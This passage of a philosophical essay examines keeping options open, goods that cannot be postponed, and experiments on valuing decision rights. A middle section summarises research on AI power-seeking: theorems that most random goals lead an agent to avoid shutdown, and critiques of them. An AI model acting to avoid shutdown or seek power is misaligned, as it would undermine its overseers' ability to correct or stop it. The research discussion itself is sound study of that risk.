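Each menu is worth the expected value of its best item. The value of a menu *M* is the sum, over every taste *s* she might have, of *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*x*, *s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of that taste, *u*(*x*, *s*) is how much she would then enjoy dish *x*, and the maximum is over the dishes in *M*. If the restaurant adds a soup that she would rate at 3 in either mood, she will never order it, and the menu is still worth 9. Adding dishes can't make a menu worse, because she can still choose any of the original ones.

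Gorno and Natenzon prove in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that liking larger menus fits an extreme pessimist as well as someone who averages over her possible tastes in this way. The pessimist values each menu by how it would turn out under her least favourable taste. She would rate the salad at 4, the steak at 2 and a menu offering both at 8. She would agree with an averager about the 100 units, since waiting guarantees her 200. But in Ruth's choice between the wedding speech, worth either 60 or nothing to her, and a weekend's pay worth 20, the averager would give the speech and the pessimist would take the job.

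Both assume that the diner has thought of the right moods. Ahn and Sarver work out what must be true of her menu choices and her later dish choices for her forecast to be correct. They also describe the case in which she completely overlooks a taste she turns out to have. For example, a diner who never imagined wanting fish would see no reason to pay for a menu that included it.

### Values that make a larger menu worse

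Some people prefer a shorter menu. A man who has given up drinking may look for a restaurant that doesn't serve wine, because he expects to want a glass and doesn't want to drink one. In Kreps's model, by contrast, the person choosing the menu is content to let her later tastes decide what she picks from it.

Other people dislike an added option because it changes the act of choosing. A grandmother has one ring and two granddaughters, Anna and Beth. If her own mother's will leaves the ring to Anna, she can hand it over with a clear conscience. If the will lets her decide, she can still give it to Anna, but she will have passed over Beth. Anna gets the ring either way, but the grandmother would much prefer not to have had the choice.

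The formula cannot represent her preference, because *u*(*x*, *s*) depends on the item and her taste, not on what else was available. Using Sen's comprehensive outcomes would allow for it, because "Anna gets the ring under the will" and "Anna gets the ring because I chose her" would count as different items. But the longer menu would then not contain the shorter one, so the rule that a larger menu is never worse would not apply to them.

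Promises work in a similar way. A couple who marry give up options, and for many couples that is much of the reason to marry. An arrangement that either could end at a month's notice would still let them stay together for life, but the option to leave would make it a different promise.

The formula can also undervalue choice. The husband who wanted to pick his wife's anniversary present himself would rather choose from ten scarves than receive the one he would have chosen. Since the best scarf is the same in both cases, the formula gives both options the same value.

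Even when someone's values fit the model, the model seldom applies neatly to waiting. Ruth's menu in June and the menu of things her pay will buy in July each include options the other lacks.

### Keeping an option and using it

Keeping options open is also different from postponing enjoyment. Someone who pays into a pension they cannot touch for thirty years postpones enjoyment and gives up options, while someone who rents a flat by the sea from month to month enjoys it now and can leave whenever they like.

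Kreps's diner eats only once, so the question of when to stop waiting never arises. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends his model to repeated choices so that it can cover decisions about how much to consume and how much to save. In each period, a person discovers how much she wants to consume immediately and weighs that against the value of the choices she would carry into the next period.

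For example, suppose a concert ticket admits its holder once, either tonight or next month. On either evening, she is equally likely to be in the mood or not. The concert is worth 10 to her if she is in the mood and 2 if she is not. If she keeps the ticket past tonight, it will be worth 6 on average. She should therefore go tonight if she is in the mood and wait if she is not.

Before she knows her mood, the ticket is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. A ticket for a fixed date would be worth 6. If she always kept the flexible ticket until next month, she would also get 6 and gain nothing from its flexibility. The flexibility has value only because she is willing to use the ticket early, which a strict policy of gathering now and choosing afterwards would rule out.

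### What random goals favour

Kreps inferred from a person's choices what she must be uncertain about. AI researchers have instead asked what an agent is likely to do when its goals are unknown. Alex Turner, who has done much of this work, asked whether most goals would give an AI a reason to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), explain the basic idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so two-thirds of the assignments favour staying alive.

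Chess programmers have seen a similar effect. A program that scores positions at random still plays better the further ahead it searches. Moves that leave its pieces free lead to more positions, and so are more likely to lead to one with a high score.

Turner's further results show that the effect depends on what the goals are about. For example, a woman at a control panel with a lamp makes three moves. Her first move is A or B, and each of the other two is a press of the left or right button. Move A cuts the power, so the lamp stays dark whatever she presses. After move B, the left button turns the lamp red and the right button turns it blue.

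Move A therefore leads to a single observed history, in which she sees only darkness. Move B leads to four: red then red, red then blue, blue then red, and blue then blue. These four end in only two states, red and blue. If every ranking of the possibilities is equally likely, the chance that B leads to her favourite depends on whether she ranks observed histories or final states.

| What she ranks | Possibilities after A | Possibilities after B | How often B is best |
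|---|---|---|---|
| The final state of the lamp | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The history she observes | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The history, including which buttons she presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The last line differs because pressing left and pressing right are different acts even when the power is off, so there are four ways to press two buttons after A and four after B.

Turner's own argument works by counting rankings, without assuming that they are equally likely. If a ranking of final states puts darkness first, swapping darkness with red produces a ranking that favours B, and so does swapping it with blue. Every ranking that favours A therefore has two variants that favour B. For rankings of observed histories, the number is four. If the histories also include the agent's own acts, each sequence of presses after A has exactly one partner after B. Swapping every sequence with its partner turns each ranking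 that favours A into one that favours B, and vice versa, so the two kinds are equally common.

If she presses buttons ten times instead of twice, move B leads to 1,024 observed histories and is best for 1,024 out of every 1,025 rankings of observed histories. It is still best for two-thirds of the rankings of final states and exactly half of the rankings of histories that include her own acts.

### Caring about events and caring about one's own part in them

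Process-based values therefore do not all bear on the decide-later plan in the same way. A citizen may want her country to change by gradual reform rather than revolution, even if both would lead to the same constitution. She cares how the change happens, but not who brings it about. Having more options is useful to her, probably more so than if she cared only about the constitution, because there are more possible histories than possible endings.

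Someone who cares about her own part may have no such reason. For a woman considering whether to enter an enclosed convent, move A is taking the vow. From outside, one day there looks much like the next. To her, a day spent in prayer and a day spent daydreaming are completely different, though neither has any effect that an observer could see. The best life open to her may well be on the branch where she takes the vow, even though that branch contains very few observably different futures.

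The figure of one half means only that, without knowing something about her values, nobody can say whether she will keep her options open, not that people like her prefer to close them off.

The general argument for keeping options open depends on whether two different acts that lead to the same events count as different results. Turner points out that including the agent's last move in what it observes turns observed histories into histories of action. Sen's comprehensive outcomes often include the chooser's act, so they belong with the last line of the table. Someone who defends the decide-later plan by counting people's own acts as part of the outcome therefore cannot use this general argument.

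Turner and Tadepalli give a starker example from another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five possible moves. They suppose that all the moves except climbing down a ladder are fatal. Most goals about where the player ends up then favour the ladder, but four-fifths of goals about only the first move favour a fatal one.

Most people care both about what happens and about what they do. Tarsney (2025) briefly considers agents like this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to dislike gaining power than to like it. These two possibilities might then cancel out, so that the agent's other goals lead it to favour gaining power.

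The lamp can illustrate his suggestion. Suppose each final state is independently worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to the woman at the panel. She also gets 0.5 from making one particular first move, which is equally likely to be A or B. Then B is best in about 58% of cases (7 in 12), compared with 67% if she cares only about the lamp. If making that first move is worth 1 or more to her, the figure falls to 50%. The argument for keeping options open therefore weakens gradually as she cares more about her own part, and disappears only when that concern outweighs everything else.

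### How far the theorems apply to people

Human values are not drawn at random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to conclusions about AI takeover that rest on counting goals, and much of his argument also applies to people. A person who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If the moral values of these four acts were reassigned at random, most of the assignments would favour harming her, but this gives no reason to expect harm from anyone with even moderate moral motivation.

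Thorstad also argues that people won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for many goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Similarly, flexible influence could be useful for nearly everything a person might want, yet not be worth what she would have to do to gain it.

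Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the method of counting reachable states. Turner's models often represent being switched off as one state that leads nowhere else, which is why so few goals favour it. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an agent can move among forever but never leave. If the number of reachable states is what matters, most agents should now choose Dreamland. One could reply that any sensible agent would see that these states are all much alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it abandons the method, which was to count states without considering what the agent values. The alternative is to accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case providing one would be an easy way to make them harmless.

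Kreps's model handles this example better. A fortieth brand of almost identical shampoo adds almost nothing to the expected value of a shopper's best choice. But showing this requires knowing how much she would like each item, which is information the counting arguments were meant to avoid using.

Thorstad reports a related result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. If one assumes little about how designers build an AI, only a few aims are generally favoured: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that taking power away from people might reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

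Turner has criticised the use of his own theorems. In 2023 he wrote that his claims about histories were correct in a narrow technical sense but practically irrelevant to alignment. In his view, a reward given in training is not the same as a goal, and real AI systems do not follow the optimal policies the theorems describe.

His work with Tadepalli had already replaced the assumption that agents choose optimally with "retargetability". A way of making decisions is retargetable from A to B if, whenever it favours A, suitable changes to its settings would make it favour B. This covers far more than perfect maximisers. One of their examples is a procedure that takes a number from one to six and chooses death if the number is one and survival otherwise. A procedure that picks A under every setting is not retargetable, and they call it "stubborn". A person who keeps a promise however her tastes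 change is stubborn in this sense, at least about that promise, and their result gives no reason to expect her to prefer more options.

Another way to make the theorems more realistic is to narrow the range of goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals consistent with the rewards an AI received in training. They find that, under some simplifying assumptions, a trained agent is still likely to avoid being shut down. A similar analysis of people would have to start from the goals that human upbringing tends to produce, including many about one's own actions.

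Tarsney takes a position between Turner's critics and the original claims. He defines an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. He proves that if one situation offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. The agent is almost certain to choose a resource that would improve its prospects whatever its goals were. Money comes close to being such a resource, though Tarsney thinks treating it as one involves quite a bit of idealisation. Free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

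These results support waiting when nothing is lost by it. But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and which set is larger may depend on what the agent wants.

His proof uses two options that we can picture as job offers. Both employers will send a new recruit to one of four cities by lottery. The first lets her rule out one city, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second lets her name a favourite, giving her a 1/2 chance of that city and a 1/6 chance of each of the other three. If she would be happy anywhere except one city, the first offer is certain to make her happy and the second has a 5/6 chance of doing so. If she would be happy in only one city, her chance of being happy is 1/3 with the first offer and 1/2 with the second.

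An undecided person therefore cannot always tell which choice keeps more options open. Tarsney thinks this matters less for an agent with a real prospect of near-absolute power, since someone who could bring about almost anything would have little need to compare. Where nobody has that prospect, pursuing power is risky and often rules out other good things, such as the quiet, carefree private life he mentions.

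He also makes the standard assumption that agents are certain their goals will not change. A woman who plans to spend twenty years finding out what she wants cannot be certain that her goals will stay the same. To choose between the two job offers today, she would already need some idea of whether she is easy or hard to please.

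## Which goods cannot be kept for later

A woman who plans to spend twenty years finding out what she wants also has to consider what will still be available when she knows. Her savings will be. For anything else she might turn out to want, she can ask four questions:

1. Can she save the thing itself?
2. Can she repeat it later?
3. Would a later substitute be as good by her own standards?
4. Can resources buy it?

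A good is storable if she can save the thing itself, as she could a painting or a case of wine. Otherwise, it is storable only if the other three answers are all yes.

An experience that people cannot save may still have an equal replacement later. Someone who works through the morning instead of swimming misses that swim. But she is no worse off by her own standards if the lake is still there next summer, she can afford the bus fare, and a swim then would please her just as much. Most ordinary pleasures are like this, so a critic of the decide-later plan needs to do more than point out that pleasures don't last.

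People differ in which substitutes they would accept, as the peach example showed. There are also several reasons why a good might be impossible to keep for later. The reason matters because longer lives or better technology would remove some of these obstacles but not others.

### Activities that last only while someone is doing them

Some goods cannot be kept for later because they consist in doing something and end when the activity ends. In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle points out that a person who is seeing something has already seen it, and a person who is living well has already lived well, whereas someone who is building a house has not yet built it. He calls building and learning "movements", which are incomplete until they reach their end and then stop. He calls seeing, thinking and living well "actualities", which are complete at every moment and have no point at which they must stop.

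The philosopher Kieran Setiya uses a similar distinction in his work on the midlife crisis. In an essay that Brewminate republished, he calls an activity "telic", from the Greek word for purpose, if it aims at a final state, such as being married or having a higher salary, and "atelic" if it has no such end point. He argues that when people pursue a telic activity, they work towards finishing the thing that gives their lives meaning. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, he gives reading, walking, parenting and spending time with friends as atelic examples, and says that nobody could complete the project of hanging out with their friends.

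Aristotle lists walking among the incomplete activities. He and Setiya probably have different walks in mind. A woman walking to the station has not walked there until she arrives, but a woman out for a stroll has already strolled after her first few steps. Setiya thinks people can describe most of what they do both ways.

A telic activity often produces something people can keep, such as a house. An atelic activity may leave nothing to keep, but nobody can use it up, and people can usually return to it at any age. Atelic goods therefore suit the plan of deciding later better than they first appear to.

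Making up for a postponed good takes time. Suppose a woman gives up an hour's reading every evening for twenty years to earn more, missing 7,300 hours in total. If she then has thirty years left, she can make them up by reading for an extra 40 minutes a day, and her savings will pay for the free time. If she has only ten years left, she needs two hours a day on top of her usual one, and she may not enjoy the third hour as much as the first.

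Setiya thinks it would be a mistake to spend all day reading Wordsworth or playing golf when something urgent needs doing, so he does not recommend living only for atelic activities. His advice is compatible with a few years of hard saving, but much less compatible with a plan that treats everything before the choice of ends as preparation, because that plan turns those years into one long telic activity.

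### Goods that belong to a stage of life

An eight-year-old likes to spend her afternoons damming a stream with her friends. Her parents fill the afternoons with tutoring instead, which will raise her income as an adult. At thirty she will be able to buy a house beside a stream, but she will not be able to play there as a child.

How much she has lost depends on what childhood is worth. Gheaus (2021), in *Childhood*, contrasts two views. According to the "deficiency view", children are unfinished adults, nothing important is good only for them, and childhood matters mainly as preparation. According to the "special goods view", which she prefers, children can enjoy some valuable things that adults cannot have or get much less from. Her best examples are children's curiosity, creativity and speed of learning, which she connects with the immaturity of the prefrontal cortex. Adults are better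 at ignoring what is irrelevant to a task, but they lose some of their imagination as a result. If the ability and the desire to explore freely both fade with age, success in adulthood may not fully make up for having missed the chance to explore as a child.

She is less sure about children's easy trust in other people, which some philosophers also count as a special good. Adults may be more guarded only because others have hurt them. In a kinder society, people might have the same closeness at any age.

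In an earlier chapter, *The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society*, Gheaus (2015) argued that the goods that philosophers had suggested were probably not special to children. She describes three versions of a snowy day. In the first, the schools close and the children play while the adults struggle to get to work. In the second, the schools email homework to the children, who grow up slightly richer as a result. In the third, the government declares a holiday, and the adults take turns clearing the roads and join in the play. She argues for the third, where people could have much of the fun of childhood later on. But even there, she thinks, letting a deprived child play as an adult would not be enough to compensate her, because play also teaches children things they need to become good adults.

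The homework world is a decide-later plan that adults made for children. Gheaus notes that people who grew up in it may not understand what others mean by a wonderful childhood. That makes it hard to judge their loss by their own standards, which the homework helped to form.

The philosopher Michael Slote thinks less is at stake. As Skelton explains in *Children's Prudential Value*, Slote regards successes such as captaining the school basketball team as "period-relative goods", which matter to the child but count for little in judging the whole life. Slote says that if we discovered that a happy and successful statesman had been a miserable child, we would not usually decide he had been less fortunate than we thought. Skelton replies with the example of Katie Ledecky, who won an Olympic gold medal in the 800 metres freestyle at fifteen. Her age does not make the medal count for less. He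 also objects that Slote's examples are rather trivial, and that a child's close friendships could count for a lot.

Piper (1986), in *Review of Michael Slote’s Goods and Virtues*, suggests that we take the successes of mature people seriously because their abilities are at their peak, not because of when in life the successes come. If human beings reached their peak between the ages of two and five, we might value those years most. Piper's explanation is more useful than Slote's view for deciding what to put off, because it depends on when a particular ability peaks. Piper mentions the popular belief that mathematicians mature intellectually between eighteen and thirty, and historians between fifty and sixty. If that is true, a future historian could spend twenty years making money first, but a future mathematician who did so would miss their best years for mathematics.

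Tomlin (2018), in *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, asks whether losing one's childhood altogether would be a harm. He imagines a boy, Dane, who takes pills that make him physically and mentally a grown man at six. Many people feel that Dane has missed out. Tomlin argues that if the same standards apply to children and adults, Dane has gained, because other people control nearly everything children do, and children often cry over trivial things. If different standards apply, Tomlin argues, the pills have turned Dane from one kind of being into another, and there is no common scale on which he could be better or worse off.

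Neither half of this argument helps the parents who hired the tutor, because their daughter does not skip any of her childhood. If free play is part of what makes a child's life go well, she has a worse childhood.

### Goods that depend on a particular person

Nora and Iris have had lunch together every month since they were students. Nora now wants to stop for twenty years to build up her business, after which she will have plenty of time and be able to afford better restaurants. If she likes the lunches for the good conversation, she can find other interesting people to talk to. But if she wants to see Iris, other people are no substitute, and by then Iris may have died or lost interest in her.

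Nora could use her money to fly out to visit Iris, but it could not make Iris glad to see her. The friendship would probably not stay as it was, because part of it is being there for each other's divorces and promotions. Some friends pick up easily after decades apart, but Nora's plan works only if Iris is willing to resume the friendship, whereas an investor can leave money in an account without anyone else's cooperation. Even if Iris is willing, they will have missed twenty years of each other's lives.

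### Being the one who does it

When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he found that Roald Amundsen had been there five weeks earlier. Scott could no longer be the first to reach it, and another expedition, however well funded, would not have changed that.

Scott still achieved something by reaching the South Pole, even though Amundsen got there first. Skelton describes an account by the philosopher Gwen Bradford in which the value of an achievement depends on the effort and competence that go into it. By that measure, Amundsen's arrival did not make Scott's journey less of an achievement, and anyone who wants to make a comparable journey can put it off for as long as they have the strength for it. The chance to be first cannot be saved for later, although whoever gets there first keeps that distinction for good.

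Gathering resources first may help someone who wants to be the first to do something. Suppose an explorer can make only one attempt. If she leaves this year with a small team, she has a 30% chance of success. If she spends three years raising money, her chance rises to 60%, provided that no rival has got there by then. If there is a 25% risk each year that a rival will, the chance that none has after three years is 0.75³, or about 42%. Waiting then gives her a chance of 0.42 × 0.6, or about 25%, so she should leave now. If the risk is only 10% a year, waiting gives her about a 44% chance, so she should raise the money. The two plans are equally good when the risk is about 21% a year.

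The explorer can make this calculation because she already knows that she wants to be first. Someone who is still unsure how much being first matters to her may lose the chance to a rival before she decides.

### Taking part while a question is open

An island will vote next spring on whether to become independent, and its residents will then write a constitution. Tomas, an islander who works abroad, could come home to take part or stay there and save money. If he returns in ten years, he can vote in elections and campaign for amendments, but he will not have helped to found the country.

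If Tomas cares mainly about what the constitution contains, it might make sense for him to stay abroad. The others may write one he likes, and if they don't, his savings could help pay for a campaign to change it. But if he wants to be among the people who decide, helping to amend the constitution later is a poor substitute for helping to write it. The island may have a second founding, but probably only if the first one fails.

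But an open question does not have to be settled by a fixed date. If the islanders agreed to postpone the vote for ten years, as the founders of Intelsat postponed their permanent agreements, Tomas could earn his money and still take part. So a society that decides later can preserve this good for many of its members, while one person who waits as everyone else goes ahead will lose it. Some of the older islanders would lose it because they would die before the postponed vote.

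Young people also face an open question of this kind about themselves. Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, finds value in the phase of life when someone does not yet have a settled self and arrives at one by experimenting. Skelton similarly thinks that adolescents benefit from taking things up and dropping them. Keeping one's goals open for longer could provide more of this to someone who spends the time trying things out, but a person who spends it working long hours at one well-paid job will not get much.

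### Velleman on the order of events

Even if a saver could have all of these experiences later, moving them might change what they contributed to her life. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman imagines one life that begins with deprivation and struggle and ends with success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins happily and ends in misery. Every moment in one life has an equally good or bad counterpart in the other, so total well-being is the same, but Velleman thinks most people would consider the improving life better.

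One explanation is that later years count for more. Slote comes close to this view. He compares a politician who gains high office after years out of power with one who gains it young and soon loses it for good, and he thinks most of us would call the first more fortunate. Velleman agrees that the first is more fortunate, but he disagrees with the explanation. A man offered ten years of success, and told only that they could come in his thirties or his fifties, might not mind which. He would mind if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a long climb and the earlier one just before a fall.

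The connection between events matters as well as their order. If the politician's hard years had ended with a lottery win and early retirement instead of an election victory, he might have been just as happy from day to day, but his earlier efforts would have been pointless.

Velleman's other example is a marriage that is unhappy for ten years. In one version, the couple divorce and one of them immediately enters a happy second marriage. In the other, the same marriage eventually becomes happy. The two lives are equally good day by day, but the ten bad years are a waste in the first and part of how the couple became happy in the second. Velleman concludes that nobody could calculate the value of a life from how much well-being it contains and when, and that extra happiness elsewhere may not make up for some bad turns in the story.

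If Velleman is right, a saver cannot move twenty years of enjoyment from her thirties to her fifties as she could move money. Learning carpentry at twenty-five can be the start of a career, while learning it at sixty-five, with equal pleasure, is more likely to be a hobby. Velleman also suggests that fulfilling a desire one has struggled for may matter more than fulfilling one in which one has invested nothing. This is a problem for someone who saves before she knows what she is saving for, because her work will pay for whatever she eventually chooses but will not have been an effort towards that particular thing.

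His view is also somewhat encouraging for her. He thinks almost any beginning could be the beginning of a good life, because later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, so a dull decade of saving might turn out to have been worthwhile. But he adds that by middle age, only a few ways of continuing may make the whole story a good one. So a woman who waits until fifty may have more money but fewer ways to make her life as a whole a good one.

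Much of the evidence consists of reactions to very short stories, and Piper shows how easily the details can change those reactions. Readers may pity the early achiever because they imagine her growing self-doubt, but a retired athlete could be quite content running a restaurant. A mathematician who succeeds late may have been miserable for so many years that success no longer consoles him. Another work called *Well-Being and Time* argues that the story of a life should count only when it affects the person's experience. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* criticises the argument that a life's shape can be good for someone without being good for her at any particular time.

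Skelton adds that the story probably matters much less to someone who doesn't care about it. That seems right for deciding what to postpone. Someone who only wants plenty of pleasant days can move them around more freely than someone who wants her life to develop in a certain order, which is a good that depends on timing.

### What longer lives would change

If people could live in good health to 500, the woman who missed 7,300 hours of reading could make them up over the next 450 years in less than three minutes a day. Longer lives would therefore let people make up missed activities almost completely. They would also help the mathematician if the extra years prolonged youth and not just old age, and Nora if Iris lived as long and still liked her.

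Childhood is a harder case. The philosopher Samantha Brennan imagined a pill that would turn a newborn directly into an adult. In one version, the person loses the years of childhood. In another, she gets the same number of extra years as an adult. Gheaus thinks that few people would accept the first version and that the second is the more interesting test. Anyone who rejects the second has to show that childhood has a kind of value that more years of adulthood could not supply.

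Her later article offers a reason. The best life may contain a variety of goods, including a child's unbounded experimentation and an adult's ability to finish complex projects, and human biology does not allow anyone to have both fully at once. Someone who lived for 500 years as an adult could finish an enormous number of projects but would have little or none of the child's experimentation. This is a good reply if variety matters in itself, though a supporter of the deficiency view would still take the pill.

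A longer life would not let Scott be first to the Pole or let Tomas help found his country, though it would give both men more chances to be first at something else or to help found something new.

### What re-creation would change

Technology might bring back some of what people had missed. A man who wanted to hear an extinct bird or walk down a demolished street might be delighted with a perfect copy. Re-creation works for goods like these, where the person wants a certain experience and does not mind how it comes about. It would not give Nora her lunches with Iris if she wanted Iris herself rather than an exact copy. Tomas could join a re-enactment of the vote, but the result would already be known and the country would already exist.

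Tomlin tests the value of childhood by imagining that people normally lived their whole lives as adults, and that a pill could return their minds and bodies to a childlike condition for the last ten years. He doubts we would give them the pill, since we spend billions trying to prevent illnesses that have similar effects. He therefore suspects that our fondness for childhood is partly a fondness for whatever is normal.

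The pill may be unattractive because it leaves out much of what is good about childhood. Tomlin distinguishes being a child from being new to the world, and a lot of a child's excitement comes from being new. To restore that excitement, the pill would also have to remove the person's memories. But Tomlin argues that a new life can be better for someone only if she survives the change into it. A pill that re-created childhood more faithfully would therefore make it less certain that the person who had saved up for it survived to enjoy it.

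### Memories, and goods that improve with waiting

People can save an experience as a memory, and this is usually a reason to have it early. Suppose a journey is worth 10 to a woman while it lasts and 0.5 in pleasant memories every year afterwards, and that she lives to 75. The journey is worth 10 + 50 × 0.5 = 35 if she goes at 25, but only 10 + 10 × 0.5 = 15 if she goes at 65, because she has forty fewer years to remember it.

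Memory can therefore prolong activities, friendships and childhoods, but only for people who have had them, and it may not preserve them well. Tomlin remembers being frightened at four when his father shaved off his beard. When he tries to recall how it felt, he uses concepts he did not have at that age, and he doubts that he knows what being a small child was like.

Some goods are better when they come later. A novel about a long marriage may mean far more to a reader at fifty than at fifteen, and a historian may write a better book after decades of reading. MIT News notes that people's reported happiness often falls in middle age and rises again later, so a woman who postpones her leisure from forty-five to sixty-five may also enjoy it more.

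Waiting improves these goods because something useful happens in the meantime. The reader gains experience of life, and the historian gains knowledge. Slote's politician valued his late victory partly because he had spent years working for it. Waiting can improve activities that take skill, achievements that take maturity, and successes that complete a long effort. It does not improve a childhood or a first ascent, and it improves a founding decision only if the other founders wait too.

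| Type of good | Can people save it? | Can they repeat it? | Would a later substitute be as good? | Can resources buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An activity, such as an evening's reading | No | Yes | Usually, if enough time is left | Yes, by paying for free time |
| A good of a stage of life, such as childhood play | No | Not as a child | Disputed | Only during that stage |
| Time with a particular person | No | Only while both are alive and willing | Not with anyone else | No |
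| Being the first to do something | No | No | No, though the achievement may be as great | No, though they can improve the chances |
| Taking part in a founding decision | Only if the others wait too | Rarely | Only for someone who cares mainly about the result | No |
| An event's place in the story of a life | No | No | Only for someone who doesn't mind the order | No |

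## What people give up in order to decide or take part

Tomas would have to give up good wages to go home and help write his island's constitution. Economists and psychologists have tried to find out through experiments whether many people would make that kind of sacrifice. Such willingness is hard to test because most people who want to make a decision also expect to make it well. A man who insists on booking the family holiday may like booking it himself, or he may just think his brother would pick a worse hotel.

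### Paying to stay in charge

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives with a game for pairs. One player, the principal, held the right to run a project that affected both players' pay. Whoever ran it chose between two versions, one better for the principal and one better for her partner, and decided how much effort to put in. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal named the minimum effort her partner would have to make for her to hand the project over. If she cared only about the payments, keeping the project and handing it over should have been equally attractive to her at that level of effort.

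For a principal, keeping the decision and delegating it each amounted to a set of possible payments with given probabilities. Bartling and colleagues also showed each principal those payments and probabilities as two ordinary lotteries, with no decision to keep or delegate, and measured how much each lottery was worth to her. On average, the lottery that matched delegating was worth about 17% more, so a typical principal had in effect refused to delegate for any smaller gain.

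Some of that premium may have had other causes. The principal did not know what her partner would do, and many people avoid gambles whose odds they can't judge. She may also have enjoyed having power over her partner's pay. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that compared the desires for power, independence from others and self-reliance. Participants in both countries placed a significant value on control, and self-reliance was their only significant motive.

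### Choosing between two equally good options

*Choosing (not) to choose*, by Freundt, Herz and Kopp, reported a simpler test in 2026. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. Lottery B gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which varied from one choice to the next. The researchers used these choices to estimate how large the prize had to be for each participant to like the two lotteries equally. For someone who cares only about the average payment, that prize would be 2,100 points, which makes both lotteries worth 1,350 on average. A more cautious person would want a larger prize.

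The participant then saw that matched pair and chose whether to pay to pick one of the lotteries herself or let a stranger pick for her. The stranger earned a fixed fee whatever happened. Since she liked the lotteries equally, she had nothing to gain from picking. Over ten rounds the researchers varied the price, and in some rounds they offered her a bonus for picking instead of charging her.

The 1,422 participants would give up 67 points on average to choose, or 5% of what lottery A was worth. This average includes both the roughly 54% who would give up points to choose (14% of the lottery's value on average) and the 27% who would give up points to avoid choosing (9% on average). The median participant would give up only 12 points to choose, which is less than 1% of the lottery's value.

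If participants had actually preferred one of the lotteries, they would have had a practical reason to keep the choice. Freundt and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. Of the 743 people who kept the choice and made it, 49.3% took lottery A and 50.7% took lottery B. The half of the sample whose earlier answers were most consistent would pay 5.6% of the lottery's value, slightly more than the rest. People who said they trusted others would pay about as much as people who did not. However, the researchers had to leave out 370 people whose answers never revealed a point at which they liked the lotteries equally.

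Ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average participant gave up less than seven pence. The researchers repeated the experiment in a Swiss laboratory, where a point was worth more. Students there were willing to pay about 22 centimes on average, though the median was zero.

Freundt and colleagues note that if autonomy is like other goods, people may value each extra choice less when they already have many. Their participants had presumably made dozens of choices that day before the experiment. Someone who would pay nothing for one more glass of water might pay a lot to keep her water supply. A low price for one choice between lotteries is therefore weak evidence about the value of what the couple with the trustee would give up, which is nearly every important choice for twenty years.

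### Whether it matters who would decide instead

Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which a coin toss, instead of a stranger, would pick the lottery.

| Who picks if the participant does not | Participants | Would pay to choose | Would pay nothing either way | Would pay not to choose | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger (online) | 1,422 | 54% | 19% | 27% | 67 points |
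| A stranger (laboratory) | 123 | 46% | 32% | 23% | 43 points |
| A coin toss (online) | 195 | 47% | 22% | 31% | 33 points |

When a coin decided instead of another person, the average payment fell by half. Among the 97 people with the most consistent answers, it was only 15 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People therefore seem to have paid in large part to stop another person from deciding for them.

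This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in France and Japan, where a desire for independence from others made no significant difference. The discrepancy may be due to the tasks. Those experiments, like Bartling's, were about the right to put effort into a project, which gives a self-reliant person something to do. Picking between two equally good lotteries takes no skill, so self-reliant people had little reason to want the choice, and a dislike of interference may have been the main remaining motive.

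Some people like leaving things to chance when they are indifferent, and others dislike it. These tastes have nothing to do with autonomy, but they could also explain part of the payments in both versions, though not easily the difference between them.

How the result applies to AI depends on why people want to decide for themselves, because an AI system differs from both a stranger and a coin. People who mainly object to another person deciding for them may not mind an AI doing it, but for those who want to rely on themselves, an AI would be no better than the stranger. Freundt and colleagues point out that some people could dislike a machine's decision more than a person's.

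### When the price goes up

*Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* examines how people responded when choosing cost more. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) had 108 American undergraduates draw cards worth $1 to $9 from four decks. On some draws, an imaginary manager let them pick the deck. On others, a different manager told them which deck to use and, if they disobeyed, made them repeat the draw with the words "Always do as I say." The researchers gave some cards the same values under both managers to compare how satisfied students were with identical winnings.

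Researchers told students that most people averaged $5 in winnings, so anything less felt like a loss. On an 11-point scale, the students rated winnings above $5 at 8.9 when they had chosen the deck and 8.1 when they had not. For winnings below $5, the ratings were 2.6 and 2.3. In an earlier experiment with 79 students and a simulated sales job, having a choice made people happier with gains but did not significantly change their satisfaction with losses.

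The students then imagined playing again and chose between job offers from the two managers. The manager who allowed choice always paid less.

| Difference in pay | Students who took the job with choice |
|---|---|
| $1 | 64% |
| $2 | 36% |
| $8 | 7% |

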